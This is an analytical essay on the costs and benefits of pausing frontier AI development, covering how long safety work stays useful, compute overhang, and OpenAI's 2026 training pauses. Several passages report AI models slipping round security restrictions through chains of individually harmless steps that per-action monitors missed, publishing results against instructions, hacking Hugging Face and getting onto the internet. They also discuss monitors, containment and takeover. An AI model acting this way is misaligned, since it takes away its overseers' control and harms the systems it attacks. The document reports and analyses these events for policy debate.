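Critics have a stronger case when they say that catch-up work goes out of date, and some of the best evidence for this comes from people who worry about AI. Christiano wants a pause, but according to Patel's summary of his views, he expects some current safety work to help only for the next few generations of models. This includes fixing reward hacks, the tricks by which a model earns a high score without doing what its trainers wanted, and building better graders, the systems that score a model's work in training.

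In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic's Hubinger (evhub, 2025) judged most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. If he is right, a developer could use a pause to make its current models behave almost perfectly and still learn little about whether a much more capable model would behave well.

How much the speed of AI development matters depends on how quickly the work done during a pause loses its value. If each new generation of models makes half of the existing safety work useless, only an eighth of what researchers did during the pause will still help after three generations. Tests, staff training and fixes for particular models probably lose value in this way. Laws also become outdated if they name particular models or set a fixed level of computing power. A better understanding of why training produces deceptive models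 should last longer, because developers will train the next models by broadly similar methods, at least for a while.

Institutions last longer still. Amodei wants evaluators from outside organisations to work inside each frontier company, with access to its training processes as well as its finished models. Parekh explains that Amodei took the idea from bank supervisors, who work on site alongside a bank's employees. Supervisors remain useful when a bank invents a new kind of loan, and evaluators who spent a pause learning how a company trains its models would similarly have an advantage when it trained the next one.

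Lawmakers can also write rules that don't mention any particular model. Under one of Amodei's proposed checkpoints, a model that could break out of common sandboxes, or sealed test environments, would need certified alignment properties before its release. That wording could apply to models that nobody has designed yet. Somebody would still have to work out how to certify alignment, and would probably have to revise the method for each generation of models, even if the law stayed the same.

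Supporters can accept that much of the work becomes outdated and still defend a pause. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky proposed repeated pauses because he didn't expect one round of preparation to be enough permanently. Patel's condition that AIs be able to align their successors suggests another answer. If each generation can safely align the next, safety work on today's models only needs to last one generation. But a single failure could spread, since a model with hidden aims might pass them on to its successors or leave their faults uncorrected.

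Both answers are less reliable if new generations of AI arrive very quickly. Erdil describes a possible feedback loop in which AIs find better ways to use a fixed stock of chips, so that ten years of progress might happen in about six months. A safety method that lasted for three generations might then be out of date within weeks. But at that rate, each month of a full pause would hold back 20 months of ordinary progress. Erdil puts the chance of this happening in the next three years at 10 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent and, unlike Erdil, wants to slow the companies down substantially.

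## The case that people adapt by using AI, not by waiting for it

Other critics doubt that waiting prepares anyone, because they think societies learn from the systems they live with. Teachers learned how chatbots affect homework when pupils began handing in essays written by chatbots, and earlier discussion could hardly have taught them as much. On this view, a steady supply of slightly better models prepares people better than a pause followed by a sudden jump in capability, and a pause mostly delays that learning.

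### Small steps

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a person. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that if AGI arrives gradually, people can "personally experience the benefits and downsides" of each system, lawmakers can put rules in place, and everyone can work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low".

OpenAI's later statement *How we think about safety and alignment* explains why the company became more willing to release its models. OpenAI once expected AGI to come as a sudden leap, and it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. Now it expects a long series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is that smooth, developers can make the next system safe by learning from the current one, an approach OpenAI calls iterative deployment.

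How well people adapt by using AI depends on the size of the steps and the time between them. Suppose a school needs a year to redesign its exams around what AI can do, and a better model comes out every three months. Four new models will have come out by the time the exams are ready. The teachers will have gained plenty of experience with AI but had no chance to apply it. Longer gaps between releases would help them, so someone who favors small steps could well support a slowdown. On this view, a pause does harm mainly if a jump in capabilities follows it, as people who worry about compute overhang expect. If development resumed at its old speed after a one-year pause, people would get the same series of models a year later.

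OpenAI's leaders now seem to want both small steps and a slower pace. Cawley reported in *'No one is prepared for the consequences'* (September 2026) that the company's chief scientist thought AI development needed to slow down. Sam Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves (Fortune, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026).

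Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, distrusts how the company uses the argument. Fortune (2025) reported that he accused OpenAI of rewriting its own history in the later statement. He also thought the statement biased the company towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. OpenAI does say it may limit a risky model to trusted users, or release only tools the model has made. These precautions are sensible, but they mean most people gain no experience of the models they most need to prepare for.

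### Adaptation comes last

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but which nobody treats as a separate species. In slides with the same title, Narayanan divides the process into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as large language models. Companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor, and early adopters start making simple apps with them. Adaptation comes last. The gap between models and products is already big, and tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful.

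*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists some of the "speed limits" that delay a new capability's effect on the economy. Companies have to build products, organisations have to change how they work, and both have to deal with regulation.

This is a good argument that people adapt through use, but it doesn't follow that a pause would stop them adapting. Existing models would stay on the market, and firms could go on building products and reorganising work around them. If adaptation really takes years, people will have enough to learn from current models throughout a pause of ordinary length. But they couldn't learn how to live with abilities that no released model has. An accountancy firm could spend a pause finding out which tasks to give its current AI, but it would learn little about competing with a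 model that could run the whole firm.

The stages also matter less for misuse. A criminal with a new hacking tool doesn't have to retrain a workforce or wait for a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore make a separate argument about misuse, and they acknowledge that many readers who accept their economics reject their views on safety. They recommend resilience against misuse, meaning defences spread across society. They consider this sturdier than trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, which "relies on a single chokepoint". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that institutions must respond nimbly to unforeseeable effects instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction".

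If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how hard AI is to predict, officials who spent a pause planning for the next generation of AI would probably plan for some of the wrong things. But Narayanan and Kapoor also want policymakers to "invest heavily" in resilience, and governments need time to hire people and strengthen defences. They have shown that a country can do this without a pause if AI spreads slowly enough, but not that it would do the work worse during a pause.

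### What a model taught OpenAI

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made a similar case about alignment in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She argued that nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt, so researchers have to try their ideas on real models and correct their mistakes. In her view, a pause would leave them with nothing stronger than GPT-4. She also expected a sudden jump in capability when the pause ended, and thought a pause would push research underground or into countries with looser rules.

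Her point about research was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because researchers would now have much more revealing models to study during a pause. Some failures would still appear only in models that nobody has built yet.

OpenAI describes such a failure in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company had built a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When staff began using it, it behaved in ways that the company's tests had missed. When a security restriction blocked it, it often kept trying where earlier models had given up, and it sometimes got round the restriction. It could do so through a series of actions that each looked acceptable, so safeguards that checked one action at a time were not enough.

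OpenAI suspended access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to retain instructions better during long tasks, and it added a monitor that tracks the whole task and can stop it. When engineers replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The company then restored limited access and saw no serious attempts to get round the safeguards in the following weeks.

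OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", but it is at least as good an example of a useful pause, because the engineers stopped using the model while they fixed the problem that use had revealed. A company can do this with one model in a few weeks, but a school system that discovers a problem with AI cannot suspend everybody's access while it decides what to do.

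The public also didn't learn by using this model, because only OpenAI's staff had it. Outsiders had to rely on what the company chose to publish. If developers keep their strongest models to themselves for long, the public will be adapting to out-of-date AI, even if it gets new products regularly.

### Lessons that come too late

OpenAI also learned a lesson from the same model, but too late to prevent a leak. In an internal test, OpenAI gave the model the task from a public contest, training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a better method. Staff had told it to post its results only on an internal channel, but it got round its restrictions and submitted them to the contest. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. One of those entries came from Claude Opus 4.7, a model made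 by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

Nobody was harmed, because the model had only given away a useful trick. But if it had published something dangerous, such as a weapon design, OpenAI could not have retrieved it by writing new tests the next day, however good they were. Hugging Face was in a worse position that month, because OpenAI's models had already broken in before anyone could learn from the attack.

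People can learn from their mistakes with AI only if they survive them. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, fears that the answers will arrive only when it is too late, and puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. Someone who shares that estimate will not want to test whether the next model is safe by releasing it.

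In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, another participant asked Narayanan whether his view assumed that defenders could build up their defences step by step, and that a clear sign would come in time if he was wrong. "Yes, I have those assumptions," he answered. The questioner doubted that defenders could rely on AIs to keep other AIs in check, because powerful misaligned systems might work together against people.

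The events of 2026 partly support Narayanan's view. The Hugging Face break-in was a warning that helped persuade Amodei and others to call for a slowdown. Fraud and exam cheating will probably also start small and get worse, so people can learn from the early cases. But an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to take control would give no such warning, and steady releases would only make people trust it more.

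### Would people understand the stakes?

Using AI might also teach voters why it matters. This is almost certainly why Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, although the subtitle of Patel's conversation with him and Kokotajlo gives the line about people not understanding the stakes without naming the speaker.

Erdil expects people to have years to see what AI can do before full automation, for which his median date is 2040. By the end of 2027, he expects AIs that can beat any game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry about as fast as a person. People who have seen robots do household work may well take later warnings about jobs more seriously.

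Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate their research in 2027. He says that unless they slow down substantially, people will probably lose control to misaligned AIs within a couple of years. On his forecast, there isn't time to wait for better products to convince the public. A slowdown would have to come first, and it would give people more time with each new model before the next one arrived.

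One chapter of the conversation is called "People are in denial about how good AI already is". If they are, years of using chatbots have not taught people what AI can do, and it is unclear why a few more releases would. The Hugging Face incident changed minds at the labs within weeks. Perhaps people learn about the stakes more from accidents than from products, but relying on accidents to teach them is worrying.

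### When waiting is worth most

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also opposes stopping now, but he wants developers to be ready to pause later. His paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of people already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. People today can expect to live about 40 more years on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400. On those figures, building it at once is better than never building it unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97 percent.

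Waiting may be better still, because safety work reduces the risk. But people die while they wait. Bostrom's simplest model balances the two and gives the best waiting time, t, as

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best wait is about two and a half years when safety work halves the risk every year, and about 15 months when it removes 90 percent of the remaining risk each year. If safety work removes only 1 percent a year, waiting leads to more deaths than it prevents, and the best choice in the model is to go ahead immediately.

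The model probably overstates the harm of short waits. Its death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5 percent of people die each year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, less than 1 percent of the world's population. With that lower rate, the best wait in the first example rises to more than four years. Counting future generations could lengthen it much further. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, from that point of view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

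In a more detailed version, Bostrom thinks a pause does the most good after developers have a system capable of AGI but before they deploy it fully. Researchers could then examine the real system and use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of fast progress, then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. His motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some scenarios developers should even hurry to reach this stage, and the best pause once they do often lasts months or a few years.

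This timetable is an assumption, although OpenAI's experience with its long-running model makes it more plausible. That model also got out of its restrictions before any public release, so a system capable of AGI might not stay contained while researchers inspect it. Developers would also learn far more from Bostrom's pause than the public would, because the public would be waiting for a system they had never used.

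### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Clumsy rules might produce paperwork without reducing the danger, and an exemption for national security might move AI work into the military. If chips and methods kept improving during the pause, AI might advance explosively when it ended, and people would have had no chance to get used to weaker systems.

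He also worries that if calls for a pause are ignored and no catastrophe follows, the people who made them will lose credibility. So far they have hardly lost any. Developers ignored the 2023 letter and no catastrophe came, yet three years later the heads of several leading laboratories called for a slowdown. An actual pause that seemed to achieve nothing might do more damage to the case for pausing than ignored calls do.

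A temporary pause could also become permanent. Bostrom suggests that the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades, and so might their successors. Grace thinks such fears are badly out of proportion, and compares people who hold them to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. Her comparison is persuasive only to people who already think the danger is that immediate. Bostrom instead compares humanity to a patient who is dying slowly and has reason to fear missing the operation.

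Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive among the options he considers. The leader would use its head start to take extra precautions and resume when a competitor caught up, so the pause would need no new regulator and would be very unlikely to become permanent. But he estimates the current lead at a few months and says it is unclear who holds it. A few months might be enough for the first burst of safety work he hopes for, but probably not for the year of fast progress after it.

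## How much time a pause would buy

A 12-month pause delays dangerous AI by 12 months only if everything that makes AI more capable stops for the whole year and then restarts at its old speed. That is unlikely, because companies that stop one kind of work usually carry on with others, some competitors may not stop, and chip factories keep running. The time that safety researchers, lawmakers or schools gain can therefore be much shorter than the pause, and for one of the mildest measures of 2026 it is a few days.

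### What keeps moving

A measure slows AI development only if it cuts one of the inputs, such as computing power or labour, or makes companies use those inputs less efficiently. Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project start from this rule in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They describe a hypothetical company that spends 64 percent of its computing power on making AI more capable, 19 percent on serving customers and 4 percent on other research, such as safety. Besides training, the 64 percent covers experiments on new methods, data preparation and the AI agents that help with both. Most of these activities could continue if the company merely postponed its next pretraining run.

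Some might even speed up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains that researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, while computing power runs the tests, so neither is much use without the other. One way to express this is an equation in which progress in methods is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

By this equation, doubling the computing power for experiments makes methods improve about 37 percent faster with the same staff. A company that postponed a giant training run and used the chips for experiments could develop better methods, then train a stronger model than the one it had postponed. This is one reason annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, would restrict the use of new models inside a company but not their training. According to annawang,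 delaying training leaves an "algorithmic overhang", a stock of better methods that developers have yet to apply.

Existing models would also keep improving during a pause, through further training and better software around them. Manufacturers would still deliver chips ordered before the pause, and anyone could keep modifying models whose weights are already public.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a dangerous model needs 1,000 times as much "effective" computing power as today's best, where effective means the computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If computing power grows by a factor c each year and methods improve by a factor m, the time in years is

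t = ln 1,000 / (ln c + ln m)

*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's forecasting model has computing power growing about 2.8-fold a year. Methods currently improve perhaps tenfold a year, according to *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, which uses the same model. At those rates, the 1,000-fold gain takes about 2.1 years. If computing power stopped growing but methods improved as before, it would take 3 years, only 11 months longer.

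This is an illustration, not a forecast, and the result depends heavily on the rates. If computing power grew fourfold a year and methods improved only threefold, the same gain would take 2.8 years, or 6.3 years with computing power frozen, so the freeze would add three and a half years. Limiting chips alone adds less time when methods improve faster.

The calculation also assumes that methods would improve just as quickly without more chips, which is doubtful because experiments need chips too. In the theoretical model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), better methods come from experiments, so if computing power grew half as fast, the length of the tasks AI can complete would also grow half as fast. If a freeze halved the rate of improvement in methods on a logarithmic scale, from tenfold to about 3.2-fold a year, the 1,000-fold gain would take 6 years instead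 of 3. But the 2025 model assumes there is no feedback loop in which AIs improve themselves rapidly on a fixed stock of chips, which is the possibility Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about. If that loop is real, freezing chips after it has begun would be too late.

### Two days, two months or a year

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed estimates of how long particular measures would delay AI. It forecasts the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is as good at AI research as the best people and can take over that work completely, and of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can do nearly all white-collar work.

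On 1 December 2026 Lifland published the group's median estimates of how far several measures would push these milestones back. Putting off one pretraining run by six weeks, as Anthropic has done, delays dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days if other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. A 14-day waiting period, if a company kept it up as AI took over more of the research, would delay the first milestone by about 2 weeks and the second by about 4. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would delay the first by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

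The 14-day wait has a larger effect than the six-week delay because it recurs with every new model, while the six weeks affect only one stage of work on one model. The wait also holds back the models that do the research, which pushes each later model back a little further. It probably delays the second milestone more because by then AI is improving so quickly that a model only two months old is well behind the newest.

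In rough outline, the forecasting model has a company divide its computing power between experiments, AI researchers and final training runs. Capability depends on the total effective computing power used in training so far. Each day's training adds more to that total when methods are better. Methods improve at a rate equal to research effort divided by a measure of difficulty, which rises as the easy ideas run out.

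*How slower does takeoff go* works out what would happen if a company suddenly lost nine tenths of its computing power. Progress would fall to a tenth of its former speed at first and then partly recover, because better methods would get more out of the remaining chips. Once it settled down, it would be slower by a factor of

N = 10^((α + β) / (1 + β))

where α measures how much research effort depends on computing power and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If ideas never got harder to find, only the loss of research effort would matter, and N would be 10^α. If they got harder extremely quickly, N would approach 10. With α at 0.5 and β at 1.25, to pick two values for illustration, N is about 6.

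The group's simulations also give a median of six, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. So a year-long "pause" that left a company a tenth of its computing power for research would still allow between one and two months of ordinary progress. The real slowdown might be greater, because the model treats all training as one continuous run. Developers may have to restart training from scratch to add some new capabilities, which takes far longer with fewer chips.

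Lifland says his estimates are highly uncertain. The uncertainty in the sixfold figure comes mostly from not knowing how fast methods are improving now. Another important number, how much research depends on computing power, comes from a poll of AI researchers. The 60-to-90-day estimate generously assumes that companies would begin waiting in January 2027 and would wait for every small improvement in a model, not just for major releases.

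Two other analyses indicate how firm these numbers are. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate delays to superintelligence. A 14-day wait delayed it by just 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, because research continued with the best model already in use, which was only slightly behind. These results fit Lifland's estimates, but they come from the same model, so they are hardly independent support. ronbodkin changed one assumption in a similar model, about how quickly AIs get better at judging whether a promising result will be valuable in practice. This moved the date for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029. That 20-month shift is far larger than the delay from any of the waiting periods, so the exact number of weeks is too uncertain to plan around.

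Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his present proposals would not provide it. Their estimate covers only the waiting period, and Amodei also wants a power to block training at certain capability thresholds. Nobody knows how much time that would add, because it depends on where the thresholds are set and how soon companies meet the safety conditions.

A cap on research could gain more time. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the intelligence explosion would come about a year later if, starting in January 2027, companies could use no more than 15 percent of their computing power to make AI more capable. They think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, but they would use it to put something more lasting in place. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean, writing as elifland and romeo, would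 ideally combine a cap with a waiting period. The cap slows research immediately, while the waiting period has more effect later, when AIs do most of the work.

The group itself wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It currently expects AI that can do nearly all white-collar work in about July 2027, so it is asking for a delay of a decade or more. A 90-day waiting period provides only a few months of that.

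### How soon the gap would reopen

People trying to adapt also care about the gap between what AI can do and what they are ready for. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that capability grows by 3 units a month and adaptation by 1, so the gap widens by 2 units a month. During a 12-month pause, leftover progress still adds 0.5 units a month to capability while adaptation continues at 1, so the gap shrinks by 0.5 units a month, or 6 over the year. After the pause, the gap widens by 2 units a month again and returns to its pre-pause size within 3 months.

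The year-long pause helps more than the three-month gain suggests, because without it the gap would have grown by 24 units that year. Capability also rises by 6 units instead of 36, so every later model arrives 10 months later than it otherwise would, and people have 10 more months to prepare for it. They keep those 10 months permanently if development doesn't speed up after the pause. But AI is still improving three times as fast as they are adapting, so they never catch up unless one of the two speeds changes permanently.

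One-off tasks are different because they stay done when the gap reopens. Suppose engineers need 30 months to make a laboratory's model weights safe from theft, and a dangerous model is 24 months away. Without a pause, they finish 6 months too late. The pause in the example delays the dangerous model to month 34, so they finish 4 months early, even though the gap between AI and everyone else's readiness is by then wider than ever.

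The same pause can therefore be decisive for one group and nearly useless to another. It helps most when people need to do a task only once and would otherwise finish it slightly too late. It helps much less at a school that must rewrite its lessons with every new model, although teachers there would still have less to rewrite during a year-long pause.

### Competitors who do not stop

If only some companies pause, they gain less time because the others keep developing AI. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) opposes a policy of "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". If a worldwide pause proves impossible, Alexander wants careful companies to stop together at the last moment, for as long as their joint lead over the next, less careful company lasts. This is something like the surgical pause he described in 2023.

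*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints a passage in which Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a race. Losing six weeks may well be substantial for the company that pauses, but Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only a few days, which gives everyone else almost no time.

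A recent Chinese model fits Amodei's estimate. In Abu Baker's forum thread, *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), another user points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scored 162 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. GPT-5.5 Pro, an American model, had first beaten that score exactly six months earlier. Abu Baker concludes that the American companies could slow down together for a month or so without risking their lead over China. That is reasonable on these figures, but it is far short of a year.

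The blogger Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, thinks even a short pause now would be a mistake. Mechanize, an AI start-up, sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent. He argues that precautions are expensive and that companies can take them only while they have a lead. If the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up, and all of them would then take more risks. He sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so he would rather save the lead for later. Someone who shares Kokotajlo's forecast that people may lose control of AI within a couple of years would have to use the lead much sooner.

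How quickly followers would catch up depends partly on how they have kept up so far. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect a slowdown in America to slow China too. Chinese companies train their models partly on the answers of American ones (distillation), and may also steal methods and weights. They would have less to copy if American models stopped improving. A follower that depends on copying could catch up with a paused leader but would need its own research to get ahead. This would give the leaders some extra time, though nobody has measured how much.

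In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) likewise thinks that people worry too much about losing a few months. America has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and Parrack considers this much more secure than a research lead that a spy could wipe out overnight. One leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast if both had equally good models. If progress sped up as much as research did, a laboratory could rebuild a six-month lead in about seven months after using it up. Parrack assumes that export controls keep the best chips out of China for that long.

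Parrack adds that a slower pace might not delay progress much. OpenAI has already lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. If more careful work avoids some of these setbacks, slowing down will delay the company less than critics expect, and so give the rest of the world less extra time than supporters hope.

Irving wants a company that pauses alone to resume if the others don't follow, which would limit how far it can fall behind. He admits this is not simple to arrange. The company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its competitors had really paused, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

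### Stockpiled chips or an AI winter

Even if every company stopped, the time gained might disappear afterwards. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang as how much leading laboratories could quickly improve their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and the rules allowed it, especially by using more computing power for training. A limit on training leads to unusually rapid progress later only if progress can return to where it would have been without the limit, and either the limit ends suddenly or developers find a way around it.

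At the growth rates given earlier, the number of AI chips would grow 2.8-fold during a year-long pause. If research on methods stood still, using all those chips at once afterwards would recover about 31 percent of a normal year's progress, or nearly 4 months, leaving a delay of about 8 months. After a three-year pause there would be 22 times as many chips, and using them all at once would recover about 11 months of ordinary progress. That is less than a third of the delay, but people would face almost a year's worth of change at once, which those who favour small steps want to avoid.

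The real rebound would probably be larger, because developers would also have more chips for experiments. By Tadepalli's equation, the same staff would improve methods about 1.6 times as fast with 2.8 times as much computing power for research. If researchers had kept developing methods on paper throughout the pause, they would also have many new ones to test.

All this assumes that investors keep paying for chips. wolajacy, who expects a pause to bring on an AI winter, says that AI's apparently exponential progress disappears when you control for the money spent. If so, a pause that frightened investors would mean that fewer new chips accumulated, and development would restart slowly.

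Epoch AI's account of how companies invest suggests that both sides may be right, but about pauses of different lengths. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes investors putting in some money, seeing what the resulting products earn and then deciding whether to put in more. Larger projects also take longer to complete. During a pause of six months or a year, companies would therefore still be receiving chips they had ordered long before. During a pause of several years, investors would see no new models and might well stop funding chip orders. Development would therefore tend to jump ahead after a short pause but restart slowly after a long one.

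How much time a pause would buy depends a lot on how companies use their chips during it. The simplest version of a full pause, as Lifland and colleagues describe it, would require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. They regard this as a stopgap until companies can safely resume training under better rules. The public would get more use out of existing models, and companies would earn more revenue, so investors would have less reason to leave. But chips used to serve customers can quickly be switched back to training, so an overhang can build up even if no chips sit idle.

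Governments could prevent a jump by lifting the limit gradually. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* favours rising caps or adjustable taxes over an absolute pause. It also warns against stopping and restarting too early. If a rebound follows, developers may have no more time to prepare for the most dangerous models than they would have had without a pause, and perhaps less. A gradual return avoids most of this, but somebody has to enforce the cap for years after the pause officially ends, when the pressure to drop it will be greatest.

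### Would anyone lift it?

Some critics worry instead that a pause would never end. Decker argues that nobody will ever know for certain that an AI is not secretly plotting against people. Its code would be too large to check without the help of other AIs, and nobody could be sure of those either. He concludes that "calls for an AI pause are really a call for an AI stop."

This is a good objection to any pause that lasts until someone proves AI safe, but it doesn't apply to a pause that has a fixed end date or ends when companies have secured their model weights. Decker also weakens the objection by adding that people can never prove they understand one another's words, yet they communicate well enough. A government could judge AI safety by a similar standard and end a pause when the evidence was good enough, just as it approves drugs whose rarest side effects are still unknown.

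The fear of a permanent stop has some basis, since Alexander says some supporters would like to "fortify" a pause so that it can last indefinitely. Grace, who considers that risk low, sees no reason to make a huge sacrifice today to prevent later generations from making the decision, since they will know more about AI than anyone does now and can restart development if they want to. Her argument is weaker for people who are old or ill, because a restart in 50 years would come too late for them.

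## What AI developers did with the pauses they took

In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped part of its training, and Anthropic put off training its next model. Both companies said they would use the time to make their systems safer. The pauses lasted only weeks, and Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week pause delays dangerous AI by a few days. Outsiders can now see what a developer works on first when it stops and how much work remains when it starts again, but they can't infer from such short pauses what a developer would do with a year.

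### OpenAI's two weeks in August

Two events led to the first pause, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In July, the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. Then early tests suggested that Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal policy on dangerous capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that this policy committed OpenAI to pause development at that threshold while it worked out further protections. OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety, so the commitment seems to have had some effect.

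OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that follows pretraining, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. It did not announce a pause in pretraining. Earlier, right after the Hugging Face attack, it had stopped its frontier models from running any research job that could execute code or reach the internet. It soon allowed a more limited version of this work, then reviewed the jobs one by one.

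OpenAI's 18 August announcement described the two-week pause in the past tense, so the pause was probably over before most people heard of it. (ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) described it as still to come.) Earlier that month OpenAI had said only that it was holding back some work on Astra. Lawmakers and outside researchers therefore probably had little chance to use the pause.

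OpenAI's engineers used the pause to seal off its research systems more tightly and extend automatic monitoring to much more of its training and testing. The monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models. A company that monitored everything with a fixed stock of chips would have about a sixth less computing power for the models themselves. The monitoring continues after the pause, so OpenAI also accepted a small, lasting slowdown.

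Engineers still had to move many Astra jobs to the more secure systems. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while researchers trained smaller models and looked for evidence that those models behaved well. OpenAI had not yet revised the Preparedness Framework. It said it was applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of training, but it did not announce any new ones. Nearly all the finished work was security and monitoring, which engineers already knew how to do.

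Safety researchers probably lost some time too. OpenAI sensibly moved safety and alignment jobs to the new systems first, which suggests that some of those jobs had stopped with the rest. When a developer stops because it no longer trusts its own computer systems, its safety researchers may have to wait for the repairs too, whereas people who support a pause usually imagine safety research speeding up while other work stops.

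Astra came out on 3 September, 16 days after the announcement. Fortune (2026) reported on 8 September that it was the first model OpenAI had rated as a critical cybersecurity risk. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) had said that the halt could delay the release, but OpenAI had given no clear release date, so outsiders can't tell how many days the pause delayed it.

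### A second pause within five weeks

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, 33 days after announcing the first pause, and resumed on 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company said it paused because a research model had gained limited internet access. This pause was broader than the first, covering both the training and the evaluation of its most capable models.

The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, published by KQED, that OpenAI decided to pause training hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites during the summer. That doesn't fit the starting date OpenAI gave later. Perhaps the company had already paused training and announced it that day.

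OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, tests its containment continually, and can halt a job within 35 seconds. By November it had also begun to require safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe enough, backed by evidence. It now reviews a model before staff may use it and again before release. Some of this work must have continued after 1 October, since 11 days is very little time to write and test such procedures.

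The first pause arguably failed. One of OpenAI's aims in August was to keep risky research off the internet, but a month later a research model got online. Either the new barriers did not yet cover that work or they failed to stop the model. OpenAI had said in August that it had only started to put the new requirements in place. But it restarted training before finishing them, so two weeks were evidently not enough.

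The incidents on government websites are weaker evidence against the August safeguards, because they happened over the summer and some may predate the safeguards. But they suggest that OpenAI needed weeks or months to find out what its agents had done. A company can't use a pause to fix a problem it hasn't noticed, which is a reason to make pauses longer, or at least to keep looking for old incidents after training resumes.

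OpenAI said it would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops. Both of its pauses followed an incident. Karnofsky and Carlsmith also favour repeated restraint, but they want it before each dangerous step.

The company also decided for itself when it was ready to resume training. It may have judged its own safety well, but it was losing money and research time every day of the pause, which gave it an incentive to resume too early.

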